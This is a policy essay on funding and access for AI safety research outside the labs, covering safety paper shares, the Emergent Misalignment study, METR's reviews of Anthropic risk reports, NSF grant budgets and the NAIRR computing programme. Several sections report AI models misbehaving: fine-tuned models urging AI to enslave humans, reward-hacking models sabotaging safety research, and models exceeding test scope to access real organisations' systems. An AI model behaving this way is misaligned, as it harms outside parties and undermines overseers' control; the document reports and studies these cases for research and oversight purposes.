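Accuracy is the only area where the companies nearly matched the universities, and the one customers are most likely to complain about. Excluding accuracy, the shares fall to roughly 3% for companies and 5% for universities. None of the papers on behaviour covered addiction or emotional relationships with chatbots, although families had already sued the companion service Character.AI over harm to teenagers.

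Universities, which have no chatbot to sell, did only slightly better than companies, so commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues also point to a lack of data about real-world use and a preoccupation with catastrophic risk, which they think spread from the companies to universities. Their criticism of that preoccupation looks less fair now than in 2025. In 2026 AI agents broke into real organisations' systems during tests, which is close to what researchers had warned about in this supposedly speculative work.

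The study's citation totals can depend on a single paper. The dataset left out about 13,000 citations of an OpenAI paper on teaching models to follow instructions, while all of OpenAI's other papers together had 17,709. Researchers also cite a company's paper when they merely use its model, so citations partly measure the product's popularity.

The classification is also uncertain. A language model assigned each paper to a single category based on its title and abstract. Strauss and colleagues are inconsistent about which OpenAI model they used, naming three different ones in different places. They also report no comparison with human judgement, whereas Chen and colleagues do in their study of GPUs and citations.

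The 4% and 6% come from matching keywords, which is an even cruder method. A study of loneliness among chatbot users would not count unless its abstract contained a word such as "addictive", but any paper that mentioned finance would count. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones were safety research. The figures are good evidence that few people were studying these areas, but the difference between 4% and 6% may not mean much.

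### A discovery from outside the labs

Outsiders can still find things the labs have missed. In February 2025 eight researchers, including Jan Betley and Owain Evans of the small Berkeley nonprofit Truthful AI, published *Emergent Misalignment*. The others came from universities, another nonprofit and AISI, except for one independent researcher. The team had given GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws.

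They then asked the model about subjects unrelated to programming. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave malicious advice. This happened in about 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a broader set that the team had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o almost never answered this way. When narrow training on one bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in general, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

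The effect did not appear in two control experiments, one that trained on secure code and one that trained on the same insecure code but had the user request it for a computer security class. The apparent intention to deceive the user therefore seems to have mattered, since the flaws alone did not cause the effect.

The experiment was cheap. The team used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, which charged $25 per million tokens of training text. If the examples averaged 500 tokens, one training run cost about $75, although the researchers' time cost far more. They adapted the insecure code from a dataset Anthropic had published and reproduced the effect in Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Other researchers, some at Google DeepMind, later found it in open models with only half a billion parameters.

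The labs followed up on the result with work that outsiders could not do. In June 2025 OpenAI researchers examined GPT-4o's internal activity and found a pattern, associated with villainous characters in the training text, that largely controlled the effect. Retraining on a few hundred good examples mostly removed the effect. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a similar effect in the programming tasks it uses to train its own products. A model that learned to cheat on those tasks also became more deceptive elsewhere and sometimes tried to sabotage safety research. Anthropic found that the bad behaviour spread much less if it told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, and it began to use this method on its Claude models.

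This is a single, successful case, and it depended on OpenAI letting customers retrain GPT-4o, a decision the company could have reversed. But it suggests that a funder can get important safety results from small teams with modest budgets, as long as the teams can modify a capable model. Explaining the effect in GPT-4o and testing it under commercial conditions required the labs' own researchers.

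### What the labs find in their own records

Some of the labs' most useful safety work could not be done anywhere else. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, for cases where a model had reached the open internet without permission. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The company confirmed four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In each case the model had been told it was in a simulation, but an outside partner's test was connected to the real internet by mistake.

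No university has such records, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing an embarrassing result. METR, an outside body, also helped unintentionally. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed some of those with internet access. Its staff noticed the gap in August 2026 while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and this led them to the fourth incident.

AISI found another incident in its own tests. It had asked Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and that its actions affected real people and organisations. AISI published a report on 4 August, and in October Anthropic published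 a study of why the model had behaved that way.

Independent testers found the problem here, but their testing also caused some harm. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default. A funder who pays for tests of dangerous abilities must therefore also pay for secure facilities and experienced staff, which small university groups may find hard to provide.

### Checking a company's risk report

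Anthropic also publishes its own estimates of how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across a model's whole behaviour would very likely have been noticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from narrower problems. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

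In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

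The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version, which included examples the company had withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since details of how monitoring fails could help someone evade it. Still, an academic who had only the public report would have overestimated one of the safeguards the argument depends on.

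The review by Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's report and did not check the underlying evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It did neither, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. But a reviewer who knows the company has a veto may write more cautiously from the start.

METR has tended to accept Anthropic's conclusions while criticising its reasons. In a review of the previous risk report, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research and development. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR's own tests of the model helped persuade it. Such reviews may benefit society even when they keep agreeing with the company,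 because the tests give reviewers independent grounds to agree or object.

In November METR published two reports based on much deeper access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. The other, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose the removal and describe in general terms what was missing.

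With more access, METR could reach better-informed conclusions, but the public could check less of the reasoning behind them. The October review, which used little private information, had no redactions. If this pattern continues, evaluators' reputations will matter more, because readers will have to take more of their findings on trust.

### Where safety researchers should work

Many safety researchers could work either inside a lab or outside it, and in the autumn of 2026 several argued in public about which does more good. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He doubted that governments would restrain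 the companies while nobody outside could see what they were doing. He wanted the labs to disclose how fast their models were improving, report accidents and near misses, and submit to independent assessment against minimum standards.

Yoshua Bengio went further in an open letter of 8 October, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (Bengio, 2026). He argued that safety efforts at the companies were not slowing a dangerous race enough, because they sometimes conflicted with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He quoted Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned from Anthropic, on the fatalism of colleagues who expected the race to continue whatever they did. He also invited readers to join organisations like his own nonprofit, LawZero, which Canada and Germany had just agreed to help fund.

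Bengio conceded the other side's main point, that people inside the labs have "vastly more information and resources" than the public. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired at the start of October, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that people in their position see risks before anyone else. They also said that they needed outside experts to work out what to do. Korbak had been METR's technical contact when it investigated how hundreds of OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. An outside investigation like that is much harder without someone inside the lab who wants it to succeed.

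Some evidence suggests that insiders change what companies do. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that OpenAI's president had dropped a planned $25 million donation to a political group that some OpenAI researchers had criticised. Staff also said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards supporting it, including an independent auditing bill in California. OpenAI replied that its positions depended mainly on how fast its technology was advancing. These examples concern politics, and Anthropic's new way of limiting the effects of cheating is better evidence that safety staff can change how a company trains its models.

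The firings show how fragile this influence can be. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, and Korbak and colleagues say they followed the rules in place at the time. Outsiders can't judge who is right. But the three also reported that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and staff who fear for their jobs are less likely to help an outside investigator.

Much of the disagreement is about who would replace a researcher who leaves. Leaving makes the lab more dangerous if the replacement would be less careful, as many of Benton's former colleagues feared. It does little harm if safety teams are not slowing the race enough to matter, as Bengio believes. One experienced recruit also makes a large difference at an organization as small as METR, which has about 35 staff according to *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). METR also has inside access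 to the labs. A researcher who leaves for a university usually loses that access, so the case for leaving is weaker unless the university can offer some other form of it.

### Opening the models to outsiders

The most common access programme gives researchers free credits. OpenAI and Anthropic have both run such schemes for the ordinary paid versions of their models. OpenAI has offered up to $1,000 per project, less than half of what the median OpenAI researcher now uses in a day. Credits make ordinary testing cheaper, but they don't give researchers access to weights, training methods or usage records.

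A few professional evaluators have the deepest access available today. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that METR's team had six members and that the company could not veto their conclusions. This removes one weakness of the October review, though Anthropic can still redact confidential details. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar access in September. Korbak and colleagues feared that their dismissal would become an excuse to abandon that promise.

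Gyges considers the arrangement at Anthropic worse than useless, because it looks like regulation but isn't. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Those supervisors have legal powers, while Anthropic can ask METR to leave. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people, and that its staff are too close to the industry to count as auditors. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a building with some lab staff.

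These objections are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to do without it, since METR has published criticisms of Anthropic that no one else was in a position to make. The objection about numbers also supports having more evaluators, including academic ones. Only a law could address the objection that companies can revoke access.

For everyone else, the more immediate problem is often legal. Companies' terms of use commonly forbid the probing that safety tests involve, and a company can suspend the account of a researcher who tries it. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and report problems responsibly, and not to close their accounts. They called these two protections safe harbours. More than 350 researchers and others signed a letter supporting the proposal.

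A company has to tell honest testers apart from people who claim to be testers only after being caught misusing a model. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance. In the AISI incident, a promise from Anthropic not to sue would not have protected the outsiders whom the model affected, so any safe harbour would also need safety conditions and a rule for who pays for damage.

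Researchers already have some protection. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, commits companies that sign it to give independent evaluators free access to their riskiest models, and not to retaliate against those who follow its conditions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary code, but Meta refused. In the United States, the Justice Department has had a policy since 2022 of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main computer crime law. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it is unclear how much it helps someone who tests a chatbot for bias or bad medical advice. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to exempt such research from the rules against bypassing digital locks.

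Progress has been slowest on access to usage data. Strauss and colleagues propose a tiered system in which academics with verified identities could see limited samples, accredited auditors could see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies would supply event logs with random noise added to protect individuals, along with technical traces of what the system did and a description of the model version. Researchers could then connect a harmful pattern of use to a particular model.

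Strauss and colleagues believe companies could do this with little effort because they already collect the data. That seems optimistic. Adding noise works well for counts, such as how many people used a chatbot after midnight, but it is much harder to anonymise a conversation about someone's illness or marriage without removing what a researcher needs to read. They also compare their proposal to the reports that banks must file on suspicious transactions. Banks send those reports to the government in confidence, so the comparison supports access for regulators better than access for academics.

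The nearest existing law is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms and search engines to give vetted researchers data for studies of certain risks to society. Legislators wrote it with social media and web search in mind. It applies to a chatbot only if the European Commission designates it as one of these platforms or search engines, and it covers what happens to users in Europe. It gives no one the right to inspect a model's weights or training.

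## Public grants and shared public computers

Laws that open up companies' data cost a government little, but they don't fund anyone to study it. Most public support for research comes as grants, which mainly pay for people, or as shared public computers, which those people use to run experiments. In the United States, NSF provides a lot of both, but researchers usually have to apply for each separately.

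### How a grant works

An academic who wants money from NSF writes a proposal, typically with a 15-page project description and a budget, and submits it through a university. An NSF programme officer asks several outside researchers to judge its intellectual merit and wider benefits, then recommends whether to fund it. A decision usually takes about six months. The university receives any grant and keeps part of it for overheads such as buildings and administration.

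Most of the rest pays for staff. *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Marcel Agüeros, president of the American Astronomical Society, as saying that an ordinary NSF grant is "primarily to pay junior researchers to work on projects". Computer science grants are much the same, so doctoral students and recent graduates are affected first when grants become scarce.

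NSF received 43,532 proposals in fiscal year 2025 and made 8,377 new competitive awards, according to its financial report, as quoted by Monmouth University. That is a success rate of 19%, down from 26% a year earlier. On average, a researcher now writes more than five proposals for each award, up from just under four. NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* also counts fellowships, equipment and conferences as competitive awards, so the success rate for ordinary research projects may be somewhat different.

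### How funding can hold steady while grants fall

NSF committed about $8.17 billion in fiscal year 2025, roughly the same as in 2024, according to an analysis by the journal Science that Briefly's *Science: Total NSF, NIH Funding Didn't Plunge in Fiscal 2025* summarises. But it made about a fifth fewer new awards, roughly 8,800 compared with 11,000 in 2024, according to Granted, a company that helps people apply for grants. The 2025 figure in NSF's financial report is slightly lower. The number of proposals seems to have changed little, so the success rate fell because NSF made fewer awards.

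The main explanation is that in 2025 NSF moved towards committing the whole sum for a multi-year grant at the start, rather than committing one year's money at a time and taking the rest from later budgets.

Suppose an agency has $90 million a year and gives three-year grants that cost $1 million a year each. If it pays in yearly instalments, it can start 30 grants every year, because $60 million of each budget goes to grants from the previous two years. If it then begins to commit the full $3 million for every new grant, while still owing instalments on the old ones, it can start only 10 grants in the first year of the change.

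| Year | Owed on old grants | Left for new grants | New grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | $60 million | $30 million | 30 |
| First year | $60 million | $30 million | 10 |
| Second year | $30 million | $60 million | 20 |
| Third year | $0 | $90 million | 30 |

The agency spends its full budget every year, but over two years it starts 30 fewer grants than it otherwise would have, which is a year's worth. The number of new grants then recovers. In return, researchers with new grants get some protection, because a later budget cut can't take away money already committed.

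NSF's graduate fellowships show the effect. Grant Witness (2026), a project that tracks changes to federal grants, found that NSF committed $110,000 to $112,000 per new fellowship in 2022–2024, about one year of support, and $258,000 in 2025. New fellowships fell from over 2,000 to 1,500, but the total committed to them rose to $387 million, the most in any of those years. The amount universities received hardly changed, because students draw their stipends at the same pace either way.

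The number of new grants fell further in 2026, when it should have started to recover if this were the only cause. By early September, Zhang reports, NSF had issued over 40% fewer research grants than in recent years. Nature reported that the agency planned to finish the year with 46% fewer new grants than its 2021–2024 average, mainly because the White House was withholding $1 billion for a project called Grand Research Challenges. If that average was about 11,000 and researchers submitted as many proposals as in 2025, only about one in seven would succeed. The withheld money could have paid for more than 1,600 small computing grants of $600,000 each.

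Republicans on the House science committee replied in June that the total NSF had issued was "very commensurate" with previous years. That may be true, but the complaint is about the number of new projects, which can fall sharply even if the total stays level.

In June 2026, NSF cut hundreds of programme budgets by up to 30% and moved money into X-Labs, which it funds outside its standard grants and which were not in the 2026 budget, according to Eos. Congress had cut NSF's budget by only 3% that year and, according to Physics Today, had told the agency not to cut any of its main divisions by more than 5% from their 2024 level. The budget Congress passes is therefore a poor guide to how many researchers will get grants.

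One argument for larger awards is that a $600,000 grant can't support the "team science" that Klyman and colleagues want. But a few large awards suit the field less well than many small ones, because nobody knows which idea will work next.

Most of these figures cover all of science, and AI may suffer less than other fields because the government treats it as a priority. In its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), NSF planned to spend $655 million on AI, about a sixth of its ordinary budget, even as the White House proposed to cut that budget by more than half. Political decisions can still affect AI research. The grants NSF terminated from April 2025 included some on detecting deepfakes, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*.

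### The 2027 budget

The White House has twice asked Congress to cut NSF's budget to around $4 billion. Congress rejected the first request and had not settled the second by early December 2026.

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| White House request | $3.9 billion | $4.0 billion, plus $0.9 billion for an Antarctic ship |
| House committee's bill | $7.0 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Senate committee's bill | $9.0 billion | $8.8 billion |
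| Final | $8.75 billion | Undecided |

The 2026 proposals come from the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*, and the final figure comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee. The House bill for 2027 would cut NSF by 20%, by COSSA's calculation in *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). The Senate draft appeared on 12 November, after what McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026) describes as a long delay. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* contains the draft's figure.

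A temporary law funded the government until 11 December. On 8 December, the leaders of both parties on the House Appropriations Committee introduced another, which would extend current spending levels to 19 March 2027 (Smith, 2026, *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027*). The Senate wanted a broader bill. Either way, the new Congress, with Democrats controlling the House from 3 January, will probably decide the full-year figure. The 2026 figure was much closer to the Senate's proposal than to the House's, so about $8.8 billion is a reasonable guess.

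Even that would be below the $9.9 billion that a coalition of science groups has requested. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that this amount would return NSF to its 2023 level. In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder, 2026), Joel Widder, a longtime advocate for the agency, describes two decades of growing duties and flat budgets. He criticizes NSF and its supporters, but credits the congressional committees that set its budget with never ceasing to defend it.

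The conditions attached to the money may matter as much as the total. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* warns that without stronger protective language, the administration could delay or redirect the money Congress provides. The House's temporary bill would keep blocking a proposed White House rule on how agencies award grants. Critics say the rule would give political appointees control over grant decisions in every field, which are now based on merit.

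### From a plan to an operations centre

American governments have paid for shared research computers for decades. The San Diego Supercomputer Center opened in 1985 with NSF support, and its typical users were physicists, chemists and climate scientists. AI researchers need machines with many more GPUs, and more people now want to use them.

A law passed at the start of 2021 required NSF and the White House science office to set up a task force on a national resource for AI research. In its final report, in January 2023, the task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years, including $2.25 billion for computers, data and other resources, and $55 million to $65 million a year for the organisation running the system. Congress did not provide the money, but President Biden ordered NSF to start a pilot, which opened in January 2024 with existing public machines and gifts from companies.

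The pilot continued under the Trump administration, whose AI Action Plan recommended a small permanent organisation to run it in July 2025. NSF asked for bids that September. On 1 September 2026, it announced that the San Diego centre would run the NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center in Austin. According to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), the Operations Center's duties include building a single website for applicants, training and supporting users, and coordinating the agencies, universities and companies that provide the computers.

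The award is $35 million over five years, the maximum allowed by the original terms in NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). That comes to $7 million a year, roughly an eighth of the yearly running costs that the task force proposed. The terms forbid the centre to spend the award on the computers that researchers use for their projects, so public funding for those machines has to come from other programmes. They also forbid the centre to do research itself or to run the competitions that choose which computers join the system.

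Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) overstates how secure the new arrangement is. NSF will review the centre after two years and can renew it for another five years, but continued funding depends on performance, priorities and the money available. These terms are normal for an NSF centre.

### What applicants receive

A researcher who applies to the NAIRR pilot describes the project in a few pages, chooses a computer or other resource, and estimates how much of it the work will need. Reviewers check whether the project is suitable and the estimate is reasonable. The process runs on a monthly cycle, separate from NSF's grant competitions, according to Granted. Successful applicants get time on a machine, credits for a cloud service or access to a model, but no money for salaries.

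Applying for computing time is much quicker than applying for a grant, but most projects need both. Without a grant, a professor may have nobody to run the experiments, and may have to redesign them if there is no computing time. If a project has a 20% chance of getting a grant and, independently, a 50% chance of getting enough computing time, it has a 10% chance of getting both.

Companies provide a large part of what the pilot offers. At the launch, Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits and NVIDIA $30 million in computing and software. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety and the effects of AI on society. The companies set these values themselves, and a cloud credit costs its provider less than its list price. Even so, the stated value of the Microsoft and NVIDIA contributions alone was higher than the five-year operations award.

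Such gifts still need public money to be useful. For instance, UC San Diego announced that NSF had given the San Diego centre a grant to help research groups use NVIDIA's cloud platform. The centre's staff set up systems for the groups and monitored how well they ran.

The pilot had helped over 400 research teams and educators after 18 months and about 900 after two and a half years, by which time it had reached all 50 states. NSF counts over 800 research projects alone, and its *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that some 6,000 students had taken part by early 2026. These numbers are respectable for a pilot but small for a national programme, given that NSF receives about 900 proposals in roughly a week.

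Among the projects that NSF chose to describe, several study how AI systems work or fail. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR computers and found that someone could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. Northeastern University is building the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that will let researchers examine the internal calculations of large models without hosting the models themselves. Cornell researchers found that AI systems got worse at untying and tying virtual ropes as the knots became more complex.

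In these examples, the shared computers support the kind of research that advocates want, but some of it might have happened anyway. To measure how much, NSF would have to compare teams that received computing time with similar teams that narrowly missed out.

### What $35 million would buy

The operations award can't buy GPU time for researchers' projects, but converting it into GPU-hours gives a sense of its size. One guide to the price is Denain and Wu's range of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, and another is a recent upgrade to a public machine. In 2024, NSF gave the San Diego centre $5.3 million to add 34 servers with four H100 chips each, plus storage and two years of support (Bruch 2024). If those 136 GPUs ran without a break for two years, they would provide about 2.4 million GPU-hours at $2.22 each. Idle time would raise the cost per GPU-hour, and a longer working life would probably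 lower it.

At $2 per GPU-hour, $35 million would buy 17.5 million GPU-hours, enough to run 400 GPUs continuously for five years. If NAIRR kept serving about 360 teams a year, the average team would get about 9,700 GPU-hours, enough to run four GPUs for 100 days. That would greatly help the typical academic surveyed by Khandelwal and colleagues, who could use four GPUs for only days at a time. With the most efficient settings they found, a team could train a billion-parameter model such as Pythia-1B five times.

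The full five-year sum of $35 million is very little by the standards of the frontier labs. Meta used about 31 million H100 GPU-hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, and $35 million would have paid for just over half of that run. Training a model that just reached California's threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 81 million GPU-hours at the same efficiency, or about $160 million. At the rate Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, $35 million would last about eight hours.

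Paying for AI agents would use up the money even faster than paying for GPUs. At the list prices OpenAI used to value its own researchers' AI use, $7 million a year would cover about a dozen people who used AI as heavily as the company's median researcher. NAIRR's planners designed it mainly around computers and data. If agents become a normal research tool, academics may most need access to companies' paid models, which NAIRR currently gets as gifts.

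### Public machines here and abroad

Governments provide more than their operating awards, because the computers have separate budgets. NSF has paid up to $10 million for a single new research computer, with yearly support and running costs of up to 20% of the purchase price. Over five years, those costs can equal the price of the machine.

The biggest American project aimed at academics is the Leadership-Class Computing Facility in Texas, for which NSF requested another $81 million in 2027. Its main machine, Horizon, should have about 4,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. The table gives estimates of how long Horizon and other public machines would each take to repeat Meta's largest Llama 3.1 training run if they did nothing else.

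| Machine | GPUs | Time for the Llama 3.1 run |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 | Under two months |
| Horizon, Texas (planned) | About 4,000 | Five months |
| Isambard-AI, England | 5,448 | Eight months |
| Fir, Canada | 640 | Five and a half years |
| 2024 upgrade to Expanse, San Diego | 136 | 26 years |

These estimates treat the German and British chips as equal to H100s and assume each Horizon chip does twice as much work as an H100. They are optimistic, since no machine runs perfectly for months and none of these governments would turn away every other scientist for that long.

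Britain's AI Research Resource combines Isambard-AI, which cost £225 million and opened fully in Bristol in July 2025, with a smaller machine in Cambridge. The government has promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. Applicants for small projects fill in a short form and can get up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, almost exactly what the average NAIRR team would receive in the example above. Larger projects go through competitive calls.

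The European Union shares the cost of its largest computers with member countries through a joint body called EuroHPC. One of these computers, JUPITER, cost about €500 million, and the EU and German governments each paid half. Academics compete for time through scientific review. Small companies and start-ups can apply through centres that the EU calls AI factories. Inexperienced firms can ask for up to 5,000 GPU-hours and more experienced ones for up to 50,000, while larger requests go through a stricter process. Sharing the machines with industry helps to justify their cost but leaves less time for academics.

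Canada has much smaller machines but simpler access. A professor at a Canadian university can register with the Digital Research Alliance of Canada and use the national clusters at low priority without writing a proposal. This suits researchers who want to try an idea before they can justify a full application. Those who need guaranteed time enter a yearly competition. The queues can be long. Canada's planned C$2 billion programme for AI compute includes money for a larger public supercomputer.

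Europe is the furthest ahead in hardware, but a researcher who needs 2,000 GPU-hours next month gains little from a machine with 24,000 GPUs if the application takes half a year. Allocation rules and support staff cost little compared with chips, so even modest spending on them may help researchers a lot. This is the best argument for NSF's decision to give the NAIRR centre an operating budget.

### Who uses shared computers

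About 71% of users of earlier US national computing resources came from research-intensive universities. These make up a small minority of the country's colleges and are the most likely to have their own clusters. The figure is disappointing because shared computers were supposed to help people without good equipment.

The 71% figure is less surprising given that the same universities do most of American academic research, so they would have most of the users even under a perfectly fair system. A better test would compare applicants from different kinds of college who had similar projects and similar equipment at their own institutions. The figure counts people rather than computing time, and large research groups may have used an even greater share of the time.

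Researchers with free GPUs still face other obstacles. To use a supercomputer, they have to move data onto it, adapt software to its operating rules and request a sensible amount of time, all of which is easier with an experienced colleague nearby. A professor at a teaching college may have a heavy teaching load and no doctoral students. NSF now plans regional hubs that would combine computers with training, and the NAIRR centre must provide documentation and user support. For small colleges, this help may be more useful than extra GPU-hours.

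### The danger of subsidising the cloud companies

Critics on the left have worried more about who would receive the money. In a 2021 response to the task force's plans, the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that campaigns against the power of technology companies, and the research institute Data & Society argued that a national resource built on commercial clouds would give public money to the companies whose dominance it was meant to offset. They said it would also train researchers on those companies' tools, making the companies harder to replace.

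The task force proposed combining public machines with commercial ones so that researchers would not depend on a single supplier. Supporters of commercial clouds say that cloud companies offer new chips sooner than a government can buy them, and that a university can rent a thousand GPUs for a week without paying for them all year.

The critics have the stronger case on cost when demand is steady. At Khandelwal and colleagues' prices, buying a machine is much cheaper than renting one for years, although the buyer must also pay for electricity and staff. A national programme with a permanent queue has steady demand almost by definition, so it should own most of its computers and rent only for exceptional projects.

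Owning a computer publicly gives a university control over who uses it and for what, but public money still goes to big companies. The $5.3 million for San Diego bought Dell servers with NVIDIA chips, and JUPITER and Isambard-AI also use NVIDIA chips.

In the NAIRR pilot, cloud companies have mostly donated their services rather than sold them, so AI Now's warning about public money has not come true on any large scale in the United States. The warning fits India's national AI programme better. The Indian government arranges for private companies to rent out tens of thousands of GPUs and pays up to 40% of the bill for approved users. This quickly gave researchers and start-ups access to a lot of computing, but they will own none of the GPUs when the subsidy ends.

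AI Now's concern about dependence applies to gifts as well as purchases. A company can choose what to give, attach conditions and stop giving at any time. OpenAI's credits for safety research are the clearest case, because a researcher who used them to test OpenAI's models would depend on the company under study. NSF could reduce this problem by buying model access with public money and letting independent reviewers choose the projects. That would send more money to the labs, which AI Now objected to, but it would give them less control over who studies them.

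### Whether the sums are too small

The simplest objection to all these programmes is that they are too small to matter. NSF's 2026 budget, which funds research across the sciences, is less than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter. The full NAIRR plan, which Congress declined to fund, would have cost an average of about $430 million a year, or four days of Anthropic's spending at that rate.

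The objection is decisive if the aim is to match the frontier labs. JUPITER could in principle repeat a leading 2024 training run in two months, but the labs have advanced since then, and a government would need a budget many times larger than any of these programmes has to keep up.

Public funding is more useful for checking the labs' claims than its size suggests. The emergent misalignment experiment cost about $75 per training run. A national programme could even afford the 1.4 million GPU-hours used for the largest Olmo 3 model, since $35 million would pay for more than a dozen such runs. Existing public computers are enough for much of the work of probing open-weight models, building better tests and repeating companies' published experiments. Researchers need the owners' permission to study closed models, so a funder who wants the labs' claims checked should ask what access to models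 a grant will bring, as well as how much compute.

These programmes are best suited to exploring neglected ideas, because early work on an unusual idea rarely needs thousands of GPUs. Chen and colleagues found that computing resources explain little of a paper's success, which is consistent with this. But exploration depends on many people getting a chance, and the fall in new grants since 2024 has made that less likely. If NSF had another $35 million for this work, it could fund 58 computing grants of $600,000, each enough for a student or two and some GPU time. That would probably do more for new ideas than an extra 400 GPUs, unless lack of compute was already holding back students funded by other grants.

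Reviewers also tend to become more cautious when they can fund only one proposal in five. NSF's 2027 plans include an experiment with "golden tickets", which in other funding schemes let a single reviewer secure funding for a proposal that the others would reject. Neural network research in the 1990s might have been a good candidate. But each golden-ticket award comes out of the same shrinking total, so a programme officer who uses one must reject a proposal that the other reviewers wanted.

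## Publicly funded laboratories and open models

A golden ticket pays for one project at a time. Some advocates want governments to fund a permanent laboratory instead, or an AI model that anyone can inspect and reuse. These two options cost different amounts, and both differ from a computer shared by many research groups.

LUMI-AI, in Kajaani, Finland, is a shared facility that will cost €387.8 million and should open in 2027, according to Rißka in *LUMI AI Factory*. Gibson (2026), in *AMD to power Europe’s next-gen LUMI-AI supercomputer*, expects it to have ten times the AI capacity of its predecessor. Its operators keep it running and help its users, but they don't set a research agenda. A mission-driven laboratory sets its own agenda and hires researchers to work on one problem for years. A publicly trained model is a project with an end date, in which a team uses thousands of GPUs for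 a few months and releases a model that starts to go out of date almost at once.

| | Shared facility | Mission-driven laboratory | Publicly trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | LUMI-AI | LawZero | Apertus |
| Staff | Technicians and user support | Permanent researchers and engineers | About 20 core people, dozens of helpers |
| Compute | One large machine, shared | A reserved supply for its own experiments | Thousands of GPUs for a few months |
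| Rough duration | Five years per machine | Ten years or more | A year or two per model |

### LawZero

Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with about US$30 million from donors. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* that a Gates Foundation grant had helped bring the total above US$35 million by August.

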